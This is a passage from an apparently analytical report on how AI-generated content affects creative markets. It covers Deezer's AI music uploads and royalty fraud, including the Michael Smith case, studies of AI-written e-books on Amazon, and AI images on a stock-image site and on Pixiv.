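| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

*Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that AI-generated songs made up more than half of June's uploads, but that share was a peak. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer statement from October, says that AI passes 50% only "on peak days". It still puts the number of AI uploads at nearly 90,000 a day, so growth may have stopped over the summer.

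AI tracks seem to have added to the other uploads, which stayed at roughly 90,000 a day throughout. Musicians have not visibly stopped releasing songs, although the "other" column also includes songs made partly with AI and any AI songs the detector missed.

Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and its running total had passed 42 million by the end of August 2026. That implies about 118,000 a day in 2026, well above any daily rate Deezer has published. The most likely reason is that the total includes older tracks that the detector found already in the catalogue.

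Fully AI-generated tracks receive between 1% and 3% of Deezer's streams, and most are never played. Deezer judged up to 85% of their plays in 2025 fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. The true average for the year may be somewhat below 85%, because only some of Deezer's statements include the words "up to", and the April statement also contains the figure "up to 70%", probably left over from an earlier release.

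Deezer also helps keep the 1% to 3% figure low by leaving AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. These tracks would probably get more plays on a service that recommended them freely.

### How the detector works, and what it misses

A song generator usually produces a song in compressed form and then expands it into sound. The expansion leaves faint peaks at regular intervals in the track's spectrum, the breakdown of a sound by frequency. The positions of these peaks depend on the generator's design, not on the songs it learned from (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*). People rarely hear them, but software can find them by averaging the spectrum over the whole track and subtracting the smooth part, which leaves the peaks. Because each generator leaves its own pattern, Deezer can often tell which one made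 a song.

Deezer says its detector is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. At June's volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than ten human tracks, far too few to affect the table.

Deezer's own researchers are more cautious. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, reached the same 99.8% with a detector trained on real recordings and artificial reconstructions of them. They warned that a detector with a good test score may still fail on altered audio or on music from a generator that was not in its training data. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, describe existing detectors as nearly perfect on untouched tracks and much weaker after simple changes to the sound. Their new version withstands one common kind of change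 by design. Scores from different laboratories don't help in choosing between detectors because, as *ArtifactBench* (2026) points out, each laboratory tests on different clips with different thresholds.

Deezer's counts are better read as a minimum, because people who upload in bulk to cheat the royalty pool have the strongest reason to alter their tracks to avoid detection. The counts also leave out AI-assisted songs, in which a musician uses generated parts within a larger work, because the detector identifies only fully generated tracks.

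### Many songs, few plays

In streaming fraud, an operator uploads songs, sets up many subscriber accounts and has software play the songs on those accounts all day. The operator also needs a way to avoid notice.

A song with a million plays and no fans looks suspicious. If fake accounts produce 660,000 plays a day across 100 songs, each song gets 6,600, which is conspicuous for an unknown artist. Across 200,000 songs, each gets about three, and no song stands out. Before song generators, collecting that many songs was the hard part of this scheme.

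The pro rata pool makes fake streaming profitable because it divides royalties by share of plays. An account that plays songs 24 hours a day has the same monthly fee as one used for an hour a day, but it directs about 24 times as much of the pool. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists that subscriber played, a fake account could never bring back more than it cost.

### What the pool loses

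In this example, the royalty pool is €100 million, AI tracks receive 2% of plays, and 85% of those plays are fake. Across all tracks, 8% of plays are fake. The table shows who would collect the money, in millions of euros, depending on what the service removes before it pays.

| Service removes | Fake plays of AI tracks | Real plays of AI tracks | Fake plays of other tracks | Real plays of other tracks |
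|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 91.7 |
| Fake plays of AI tracks | 0 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 93.3 |
| All fake plays | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 99.7 |

AI tracks collect €2 million if the service removes nothing and about €0.3 million if it discards their fake plays, so most of the direct loss to musicians from AI tracks comes from fake plays. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and only 70% of those were fake, they would collect about €0.9 million after the service discarded the fake ones, which is still under 1% of the pool.

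The table also shows that AI tracks account for only about a fifth of the fake plays. The other four fifths go to songs that Deezer does not class as AI, presumably including some by real musicians who bought plays to look popular.

These sums are a poor guide to the future. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and PMP Strategy, a consultancy, which estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. CISAC represents the people whose income is at stake, and Deezer took part in the study. For streaming royalties alone to fall by a quarter, AI songs would have to make up about a quarter of genuine listening, compared with roughly 0.3% on Deezer now. Composers also earn from advertisements, films and background music, where a business can replace them with AI without any listener choosing it. A streaming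 service's figures don't cover that kind of replacement.

### The case of Michael Smith

The best-documented fraud of this kind began years before Suno existed. Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, started it in 2017 with human-made songs. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he first used a music publicist's catalogue and then tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In October 2018 he wrote to two associates, "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

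That year Smith began working with the head of an AI music company. Under their contract, he would get 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum fee, a song cost him between 20 cents and $2. The supplier told him the songs were "instant music", not music. The files arrived named with random strings of letters and numbers, and Smith gave them generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and generated artist names such as Calm Baseball.

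In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a forecast. He had 1,040 accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent a play, he expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in around $95 a month, many times the price of a subscription. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that in one month of 2023 his accounts produced 80.9 million plays, about four times the forecast. But he earned less per play than he had expected. In February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

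Companies raised concerns about Smith years before his scheme ended in 2024. One distributor questioned a song in March 2018, and that October it told him it had received several reports of abuse and planned to remove his releases. In March 2019, a streaming platform told another distributor that it believed he was faking plays. Smith denied everything each time.

He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced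 To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes this as the department's first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud. Denmark had already convicted a streaming fraudster.

The royalty pool is fixed, so the $8 million came out of other rights holders' shares, apart from what Smith's own subscriptions had paid in. His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artist or songwriter. They were partly right, because the loss was spread over seven years and across every rights holder on at least four services, and probably no musician could have found it on a royalty statement. Losses spread this thinly give no single victim a reason to sue, which is a good argument for prosecution.

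### What the services do about it

Deezer discards plays it judges fake before it pays royalties, keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, and has labelled albums that contain them since June 2025. The label covers the whole album even if only one track on it is AI, which Deezer says reduces mistakes. In July 2026 the company announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those nobody has played for six months. Most AI tracks are never played, so the second rule could remove most of them. Deezer also plans to add a switch that hides AI music from search results by the end of 2026.

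Deezer still pays for AI songs that people really play. YouTube's new rule bars paying subscription money for fully AI-generated tracks. Under that rule, the €0.3 million in the example would also go to other artists, but so would the earnings of any AI song that became a genuine hit.

Spotify, the largest service, has focused on spam and small payments. In September 2025 it announced that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months. Venable cites this figure as evidence of the scale of the problem. It works out to about 205,000 tracks a day, nearly twice what Deezer was then receiving in total, so many of them must have been older uploads or tracks that Spotify stopped before release. Spam is also a wider category than AI-generated music, since it includes duplicates and very short tracks that people upload to multiply plays.

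Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. This removes the reward for uploading thousands of songs that each get a few dozen plays, but it does less against bots. The 661,440 plays a day that Smith forecast come to 241 million a year. Spread over 200,000 songs, that is about 1,200 plays each, which is enough to qualify with only about three plays a day. The threshold also takes a little money from human musicians with very small audiences.

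Spotify and Apple Music both charge suppliers for tracks whose plays they find to be fake. Apple sets the charge as a percentage of the royalties. These penalties give distributors a reason to question a customer who arrives with 10,000 songs. Smith's distributors questioned him, but he could deny the fraud and take his songs to another company.

Deezer has licensed its AI-music detection tool to other companies since January 2026. Billboard, which compiles the main American music charts, uses it to help determine which charting songs are AI-generated.

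### AI songs that people chose

A few AI acts have found audiences that aren't just bots. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated rock band, had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025, when its profile began describing it as a synthetic project. But playing one song is enough to count as a monthly listener, and playlists probably supplied many of them, so the number doesn't show how many people cared about the band.

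Xania Monet is a stronger case. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the act's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs. In September 2025 she signed with the music company Hallwood Media in a deal reportedly worth up to $3 million, and the songs later reached a Billboard radio chart. Like Neuro-sama, the act has a human author whom listeners can follow.

That November, "Walk My Walk" by the AI country act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Few people still pay for downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough for first place. Headlines about a number one AI country song made it sound far more popular than that.

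Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In a separate survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who use streaming thought they had no such tracks. Many of them had probably saved some without knowing it.

The 57% is compatible with AI's 0.3% share of genuine plays. If people keep 500 songs each and AI songs are scattered among them at random, one AI song in about 600 is enough for 57% of people to have at least one. Real collections are less even, since someone who likes AI music may save dozens of AI songs, so the true share of AI songs could be higher. People who switched services may also differ from those who stayed, and some may have left because of AI music. Still, a great many of them had saved AI songs that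 their former services showed them.

### The licences with Suno and Udio

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the music generators Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno.

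Udio agreed to become a closed service, where subscribers can make and play songs but cannot take them elsewhere. Suno agreed to replace its models with new ones trained on licensed music, end downloads for free accounts and cap them for paying ones. Both let artists decide whether users may generate songs with their names or voices.

The licences let record companies, and artists who agree to take part, earn money when someone makes an AI song. This income comes from outside the streaming pool, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone plays the song. It also means the companies benefit from the growth of a product that competes with their own catalogues.

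Their effect on flooding depends on whether songs can leave the generator. A song that stays inside Udio can't reach Deezer or draw from its royalty pool. Suno's cap makes each uploaded song more expensive, which matters to someone whose songs get ten plays each. It would have mattered little to Smith, who at 0.3 cents a play needed only about 330 plays to recover a dollar.

Deezer's counts do not yet show any effect from the Warner settlements. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports 50,000 AI uploads a day in November 2025, the month of the settlements, and by June 2026 there were 90,000 a day. Some of the new terms were due to take effect only during 2026, so the counts for the coming year will be a better test. Smith's supplier in 2018 was neither Suno nor Udio, and a fraudster who is shut out of both can still use a generator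 that has signed no agreement.

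## Books on Amazon: what readers gained and authors lost

On Deezer, fully AI-generated songs get at most 3% of plays. Book buyers have been more receptive, according to two studies of Amazon's e-book market. Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that monthly releases tripled, mainly estimate how much readers gained from the increase. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how sales of novels written without AI changed.

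### Where the new books are

Reimers and Waldfogel counted each month's new e-books by searching Amazon in 30 categories. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports, fivefold in self-help and threefold in romance, but only about 30% in general literature and fiction. The economists had expected romance to be affected most because it sells so well, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

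Amazon told the Times that its internal figures did not show growth on this scale, but it would not share them. Records of ISBNs, the codes that identify books in the trade, don't settle the matter. The number of new ISBNs fell between 2023 and 2024, and self-published titles with an ISBN then rose by 39% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million. Many Kindle authors never apply for an ISBN, so these records could easily miss most of the new books.

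### Turning ratings into readers

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customers who had rated each book as a proxy for sales. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they recorded the counts on 6 February and 5 April 2026, worked out how fast the number of ratings grows for books of each age, and projected every book's total to six years after its release. They gave books without ratings a small expected number, based on how often unrated books of the same age gained ratings during those two months.

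The researchers checked their use of ratings against estimated Amazon sales from 2017 to 2022. Seven months after publication, the correlation between sales and ratings (both in logarithms) was about 0.6, which is good enough to compare thousands of books but not to judge a single one. Those books also predate AI writing tools, and readers of AI books may leave ratings more or less often. The researchers therefore used each book's Amazon sales rank on 5 April as a second measure.

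Compared with human-written books released in the same category and month, AI books received about 61% fewer projected ratings. Their sales ranks were about 35% worse, or more than twice as bad if books with no recent sales are ranked last. Their average rating was 0.2 stars lower.

### The average book, the middle and the top

Since AI books do worse and now make up over half of releases, the average new book has fewer readers than before 2022. Human-written books do about as well as they used to.

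The average book matters less to a reader than the books near the top of the list. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books at the same rank, such as the 300th most-rated title released in a category in one month and the 300th in another. Beyond rank 600, a 10% increase in releases went with a roughly 12% increase in projected ratings at a given rank. They detected no change among the top 200 in each category and month.

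Readers who buy only the most popular new titles have therefore gained nothing measurable, but those who read several mysteries a month have more decent ones to choose from. In Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), the writer, who reads a lot of mysteries, thinks AI could have improved some of the middling ones. He calls the wider choice of books a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the poor ones.

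### What the nested logit model estimates

To put a size on the gain, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit model. It treats each reader as choosing between all of a year's new e-books and buying none of them, and infers each book's appeal (*δ*) from how many people chose it. "Nested" means that the new books form a group whose members can be closer substitutes for one another than for anything outside it. A number between 0 and 1, *σ*, sets how close. Consumer surplus is then proportional to

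ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

When *σ* is 0, this reduces to ln(1 + Σe^δ). When *σ* is near 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other new books and adds little surplus. The researchers set *σ* at 0.443, a value from their earlier work on book ratings. They compute the surplus from all of a year's releases and compare it with the surplus without the AI books.

The table gives the results. The share of use is calculated from the formula, not taken from the study. Removing books that account for a fraction *a* of all use shrinks the surplus by a factor of about (1 − *a*)^(1−σ).

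| Year | New e-books | AI share of releases | AI share of use | Gain in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | about 1% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | about 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | about 12% | 7.2% |

The 53% is an average for 2025, and the share passed 60% during the year. The gain for 2025 rises to 9.8% if *σ* is 0.25 and falls to 3.2% if it is 0.75.

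The model also implies a loss for human authors. When AI books are a small part of the market, *σ* is roughly the fraction of their readers who would otherwise have chosen another of that year's books. If *σ* is 0.443, human-written titles released in 2025 would have had about 5% fewer readers than without AI. If it is 0.75, the loss is 9%. These figures exclude readers who gave up an older book for an AI one, because the model counts older books among the alternatives to buying a new one.

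The 7.2% is a percentage of the surplus from one year's new e-books, and people also read many older ones. The model leaves out the effort of searching through three million titles. It also assumes that buyers got what they thought they were paying for. Amazon requires authors to tell it when text is AI-generated but doesn't tell customers, so the model counts a sale as a gain even if the buyer would have refused an AI-generated book.

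### How the estimate shrank

The paper's first version, from January 2026, estimated a much larger gain, of a quarter to a half, once the market had settled at the new rate of production. That version had no AI detector and compared books from before and after the arrival of language models, so its estimate mixed the effect of AI with that of everything else that had changed.

In May, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of the paper it publishes, gave lower figures. If authors had written as many books as before at the new, lower average quality, surplus would have fallen by 13%. But output rose from 3.6 million books in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, which turned the loss into a gain of about 5%. At the peak rate of output, the gain would be about 10%.

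The 7.2% comes from the revision of the same month, which applied the detector to book previews. In the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) conclude that AI books raised surplus "only modestly", and the abstract no longer gives a percentage. The new title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which is a better description because a count of ratings measures how many people read a book and is weak evidence of how good it is.

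### New authors and established ones

More than 40% of the 2023–25 books by authors who had published nothing before 2023 contained AI-generated content. The figure was about 10% for authors who had published before, and lower still for the more successful of them. Part of the gap between AI and human-written books therefore reflects who uses AI.

Reimers and Waldfogel separated the effect of AI from differences between authors by comparing books by the same author. Across all authors in this smaller sample, a book containing AI had about 78% fewer projected ratings in 2025 than one without. When the same author wrote both, the book containing AI had about 29% fewer. Most of the gap therefore comes from weaker authors taking up the tools.

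To see whether the flood drove established authors away, the study collected every book released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, economics and mysteries with women detectives. It followed authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 and accounted for how output changes over a career. These authors' output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose above its earlier level from 2024.

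The latest revision adds that established authors kept up a stable output of books without AI, so most of their additional books must contain it. This is good evidence that few of them stopped writing, at least through 2025. It doesn't show how much they earned, because an author can publish more books in response to each one bringing in less.

### 14,419 novels and their daily sales

Chakrabarty and colleagues used actual sales data, which one of the five largest publishers gave them. The data cover daily sales, prices and ranks for about 500,000 e-books, which make up about 95% of e-book sales on Amazon. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026 and followed it until the end of June 2026. They left out titles whose sales rank never reached the top 1.5 million, which removed books that hardly anyone bought.

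They then obtained the full text of each novel, by asking authors, borrowing from libraries or buying it, and ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter. A novel has "substantial" AI text if the detector flags more than 25% of its passages, and "light" AI text if it flags at least one passage but no more than 25%. The sales figures below cover pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

| AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
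|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The light group is the least reliable, because one wrongly flagged passage can put a human-written novel in it. Pangram's false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that applied to each of 250 passages in a novel, about one human-written novel in ten would be put in this group. The threshold for "substantial" matters less. With a cutoff of 50%, the AI novels still have a smaller share of sales (7.9%) than of titles (15%).

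Novels with substantial AI text rose from almost no sales at the start of 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. Each week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the top 25 novels in each genre from their sample. By the end, 31% of the new arrivals on these lists had substantial AI text. The best-selling AI novel sold 80,431 copies in a year, bringing in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

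Few of the people behind these books came close to that. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Some have never sold a copy. The romance novelist Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 AI-assisted novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 each. In a Guardian interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), she says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month. That would reward fast publishing even when individual books sell poorly.

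Of 824 authors who released a novel with substantial AI text, fewer than half (385) released another. Three quarters of those 385 then published more per month than before.

### Whether human authors earned less

Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect on everyone else dilution, meaning that the number of books grows faster than reader spending, so the average book earns less. Their most striking figures are also their weakest evidence. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels released in the sample grew 38-fold, the number that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by about half.

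But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so its catalogue starts almost empty. Even if the number of releases per quarter had stayed constant, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters. Most novels also sell best when they are new, so revenue per selling book would fall as older titles accumulated, even in a healthy market.

Comparing launch periods avoids this problem because every novel gets the same 90 days. Among novels with no AI text, those released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of the eight genres. Poorly selling AI books can't have produced this result by pulling down an average, because the comparison excludes them. But revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading, before falling in 2025.

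The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI arrived latest and had the least presence, and where revenue per human-written novel rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence against a general slump in the market. It is suggestive, but one genre may have done well for other reasons, and they acknowledge that their comparisons show only associations. Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, is less cautious. Its headline describes AI books as "coming at the expense of paychecks for human authors".

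Kindle Unlimited may increase authors' losses. Subscribers pay Amazon a monthly fee, and Amazon divides a pool of money among authors according to pages read. In genres with more books in the service, the sales lead of human-written novels over novels with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. The panel does not separate subscribers' reading from ordinary purchases, and the study calculates revenue as copies times price. Its revenue figures therefore measure what readers spent, which can differ a good deal from what authors received.

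These results matter in court because, in the United States, whether an AI company may train on books without permission depends partly on how much this harms the market for those books. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a flood of competing works could decide such a case, but found that the authors suing Meta had not supplied the evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study as such evidence. It would be stronger with data from before 2023 and from a source other than a large publisher, since publishers have an interest in the result.

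The researchers also looked for borrowed phrasing. Among the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 45% of the words belonged to phrases of five words or more that occur in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, compared with 38% for human-written bestsellers in the sample and 19% for prize-winning fiction. The human-written bestsellers were therefore much closer to the AI novels than to the prize-winners. These figures don't show that AI copied any particular book.

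### Why the two studies differ

Reimers and Waldfogel find AI in over half of 2025's books, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find substantial or light AI use in 37% of their novels. Differences between the samples can explain the lower figure. AI is less common in fiction than in travel guides or computer manuals, the novels go back to early 2023, and leaving out books that never sold removes a great many AI titles. The detection method can't explain it, because searching the whole text should find more AI than searching a 1,000-word preview.

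The same filter explains why AI books look much stronger in the second study, where novels with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as novels with none. In the first study, the 2025 shares imply that the average AI book had about an eighth as many readers as the average human-written one. That comparison includes AI titles nobody bought and human-written bestsellers from traditional publishers, which are almost entirely missing from the second study's sample of novels.

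The findings on human-written books conflict, with projected ratings roughly level but launch revenue for human-written novels down. Both can be true, since a decline in self-published romance and thrillers might barely show in an average across 30 categories. The projections for 2025 books also assume that their ratings will grow as those of older books did. If human-written books now fade faster because new books displace them on Amazon's pages, the projections will be too high.

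The daily sales are better evidence of how genre fiction authors fared, and the broader sample is better evidence for readers. The nested logit model implies a loss of about 5% of readers, which would be hard to see in projected ratings. It could still hurt a self-published novelist in a crowded genre, where the loss would probably be greater.

### Did more attempts bring more hits?

Waldfogel had argued that cheap production helps readers because nobody can predict which titles will succeed. Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the paper, compares releasing more titles to taking more shots on goal. For books, the prediction has held in the middle of the market but not at the top, at least up to the end of 2025. Releases more than doubled, but the 200 most popular books in a typical category and month attracted no more readers than before.

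This is probably because the argument only holds if the new titles are about as promising as the old ones. That was roughly true in music, where digital recording let in musicians whom the labels had turned down. AI let in many authors with little experience, and it made books less appealing even when their authors had some experience.

AI books' failure at the top may not last. AI's share of use doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the ratings gap between AI and human-written books is narrowing, mostly because stronger authors are taking up AI. The gap has also narrowed slightly among books by the same author, which Reimers and Waldfogel attribute to better technology. By mid-2026, AI novels regularly reached the top 25 in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample. Those lists always have 25 places, however, so an AI novel can take a human author's place without being better than the book it replaces.

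## Stock images and anime art: how far AI pushes out human makers

Neither Amazon study could compare the site's books with a similar market that AI had not reached, because AI books had spread to every genre. Two image websites allow that kind of comparison. One sells stock images, which are ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, and accepted AI images in only some categories. The other, Pixiv, hosts art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). When a good AI generator for this style arrived, it could imitate Pixiv's single illustrations much better than its comics.

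### A rule that split one market in two

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if artists labeled them and did not use AI for pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news. After the rule took effect six months later, AI images could appear in searches for "tennis ball" but mostly not in searches for "Starbucks".

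Researchers can use this split for difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Suppose monthly uploads for the open keywords rise from 100 to 180, while uploads for branded keywords fall from 100 to 90 because advertisers are spending less. Judging by the open keywords alone, AI would seem to have raised uploads by 80%. But without AI, uploads for the open keywords would presumably have fallen to 90 too, so AI doubled them.

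The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same proportion without AI. Goldberg and Lam followed 1,841 keywords, 395 of them brands, and found that uploads, artists and sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the announcement. But before AI, 82% of new images for branded keywords sold, compared with 24% for the rest. Artists can also move between the groups. If a photographer stops taking pictures of tennis balls and starts taking pictures of Starbucks cafés, human output falls in one group and rises in the other, so the method counts the move twice. Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results when they chose the comparison group in other ways.

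The site's AI labels are more reliable than most. People and software screen every upload, and the site suspends artists who lie about using AI. Lying also gains them little, because the site charges the same price for every image.

### What happened to makers and buyers

Goldberg (2026) presented the latest estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a seminar at Northwestern University. In the table, "human-made" means made without generative AI.

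| Effect of admitting AI | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Images sold | +82% | −28% |
| Predicted appeal to buyers | +10% | +2% |

For a group of keywords that used to bring in 100 new images and 100 sales a month, these estimates imply 236 new images now, 85 of them human-made, and 182 sales, 72 of them human-made. AI would then account for about 64% of new images and, since every image costs the same, about 60% of both sales and revenue. AI songs on Deezer get a far smaller share of plays. These figures are rough because the estimates are averages across keywords of very different sizes. In the 2025 version, AI's share of new images after the announcement was only 36%, probably because that period includes the six months before the rule took effect.

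In this example, AI images gained 110 sales and human-made images lost 28, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of new human-made images. The rest were not necessarily extra purchases. Goldberg and Lam explain that the site shows only whether an image has ever been sold, so their measure counts new images that sold at least once. A customer who licenses a new AI picture instead of a three-year-old photograph adds to the count without buying more.

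Human artists' combined income from new images probably fell by about 28%, in line with their sales. The number of active human artists fell by 29%, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed, even though each uploaded about 20% more images. The remaining artists probably sell less than they did before, because those who left seem to have been the weaker sellers, and their departure alone should have raised the average. Some of the missing 29% are still on the site but have switched entirely to AI, so they are no longer in the human count.

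Much of the decline in human-made uploads came before the site opened to AI images. In the 2025 version, these uploads fell by 14% in the six months between the announcement and the opening, and were down 20% after that. Many artists apparently cut back or left because of what they expected to happen.

Buyers gained a wider choice and more appealing images. To measure appeal, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the announcement to predict which ones sell. Given one image that sold and one that did not, it picks the one that sold about 72% of the time. By this measure, even human-made images improved slightly, which suggests that the least appealing work disappeared. Goldberg says this is what people traditionally hope competition will do (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). But sales became more concentrated among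 the remaining human artists, so some of those who left must have been selling a fair number of images.

The gains to buyers have limits. The new human-made images on offer became more appealing, but the ones people bought did not measurably do so. Goldberg and Lam think the volume of AI images made the best human work harder to find. Goldberg's latest analysis also shows AI images concentrating in a narrow range of styles and subjects, which may limit their value, while human artists move into niches.

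Human-made output fell by 17% in keywords that mostly return pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The site requires a signed release from any recognisable person, which a photographer can get from a model but which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. Larger markets declined more on most measures, although the 2025 paper warns that small, niche markets are particularly at risk. Human-made output fell by 13% in the smaller half of the markets and 25% in the larger half, and sales fell by 23% and 38% respectively. Only the chance that a given human-made image would sell fell further in the smaller markets.

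### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Viewing pictures on Pixiv is free. Artists who earn money there do so through paid subscriptions, requests or printed books. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service NovelAI, for as little as $10 a month. The generator was much better at anime-style art than earlier tools. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of new comics.

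The gap arose because the generator is partly random and produces a different picture from the same prompt each time. Kim and colleagues show two images of a guitarist made from one prompt, in which the clothes and the fittings on the guitar don't match. This doesn't matter for a single illustration, but in a comic the same guitarist has to appear in every panel, with the same hair, clothes and guitar.

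Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch, up to March 2023. Illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, or by 11.3% excluding AI-generated posts. Uploads fell by about 15% among the most productive 1% of illustrators but rose by about 7% among the less productive half. They speculate that AI helps less experienced artists with sketches and details. Earlier studies, which looked only at prominent artists and photographers, found falls of 21% to 38%.

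The 10.1% fall is an average over illustrators who are mostly hobbyists. Only 2.3% of the illustrators linked to something for sale in most of their posts, and Kim and colleagues estimate a larger fall for them, 14.3%. That estimate is less convincing than it looks because it compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, whose uploads had risen by about 12% relative to other comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, uploads fell by about 4% among commercial illustrators and 9.4% among non-commercial illustrators.

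Attention to illustrators fell far more than their output did. Viewers on Pixiv can bookmark posts to save them, and after the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Part of this drop may come from viewers switching from illustrations to comics, which would lower bookmarks for one and raise them for the other. Bookmarks had begun to diverge shortly before the launch, around the time of Comic Market, a huge fair for self-published work that was holding its first summer event since the pandemic. The later fall was much larger and lasted for months, so the fair can't explain most of it.

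AI images were spread unevenly across Pixiv, where most artists draw characters from existing franchises such as *Pokémon* or the video game *Genshin Impact*. Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations for each franchise by the number of illustrations it had received before the launch. For a franchise where this ratio was one half, their estimates imply about 45% fewer bookmarks per illustration, but only 7% fewer uploads, than for a franchise without AI images. The statistical evidence is very strong for the link with bookmarks but weak for the link with uploads, where a slope that steep would turn up by chance about one time in 13.

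Illustrators in the most affected areas also changed what they drew, much as the stock photographers did. Among the 15% most exposed, the share of tags (labels describing a picture) that were common on AI images fell by roughly two percentage points, from about 20%. These artists also began drawing from a wider range of franchises.

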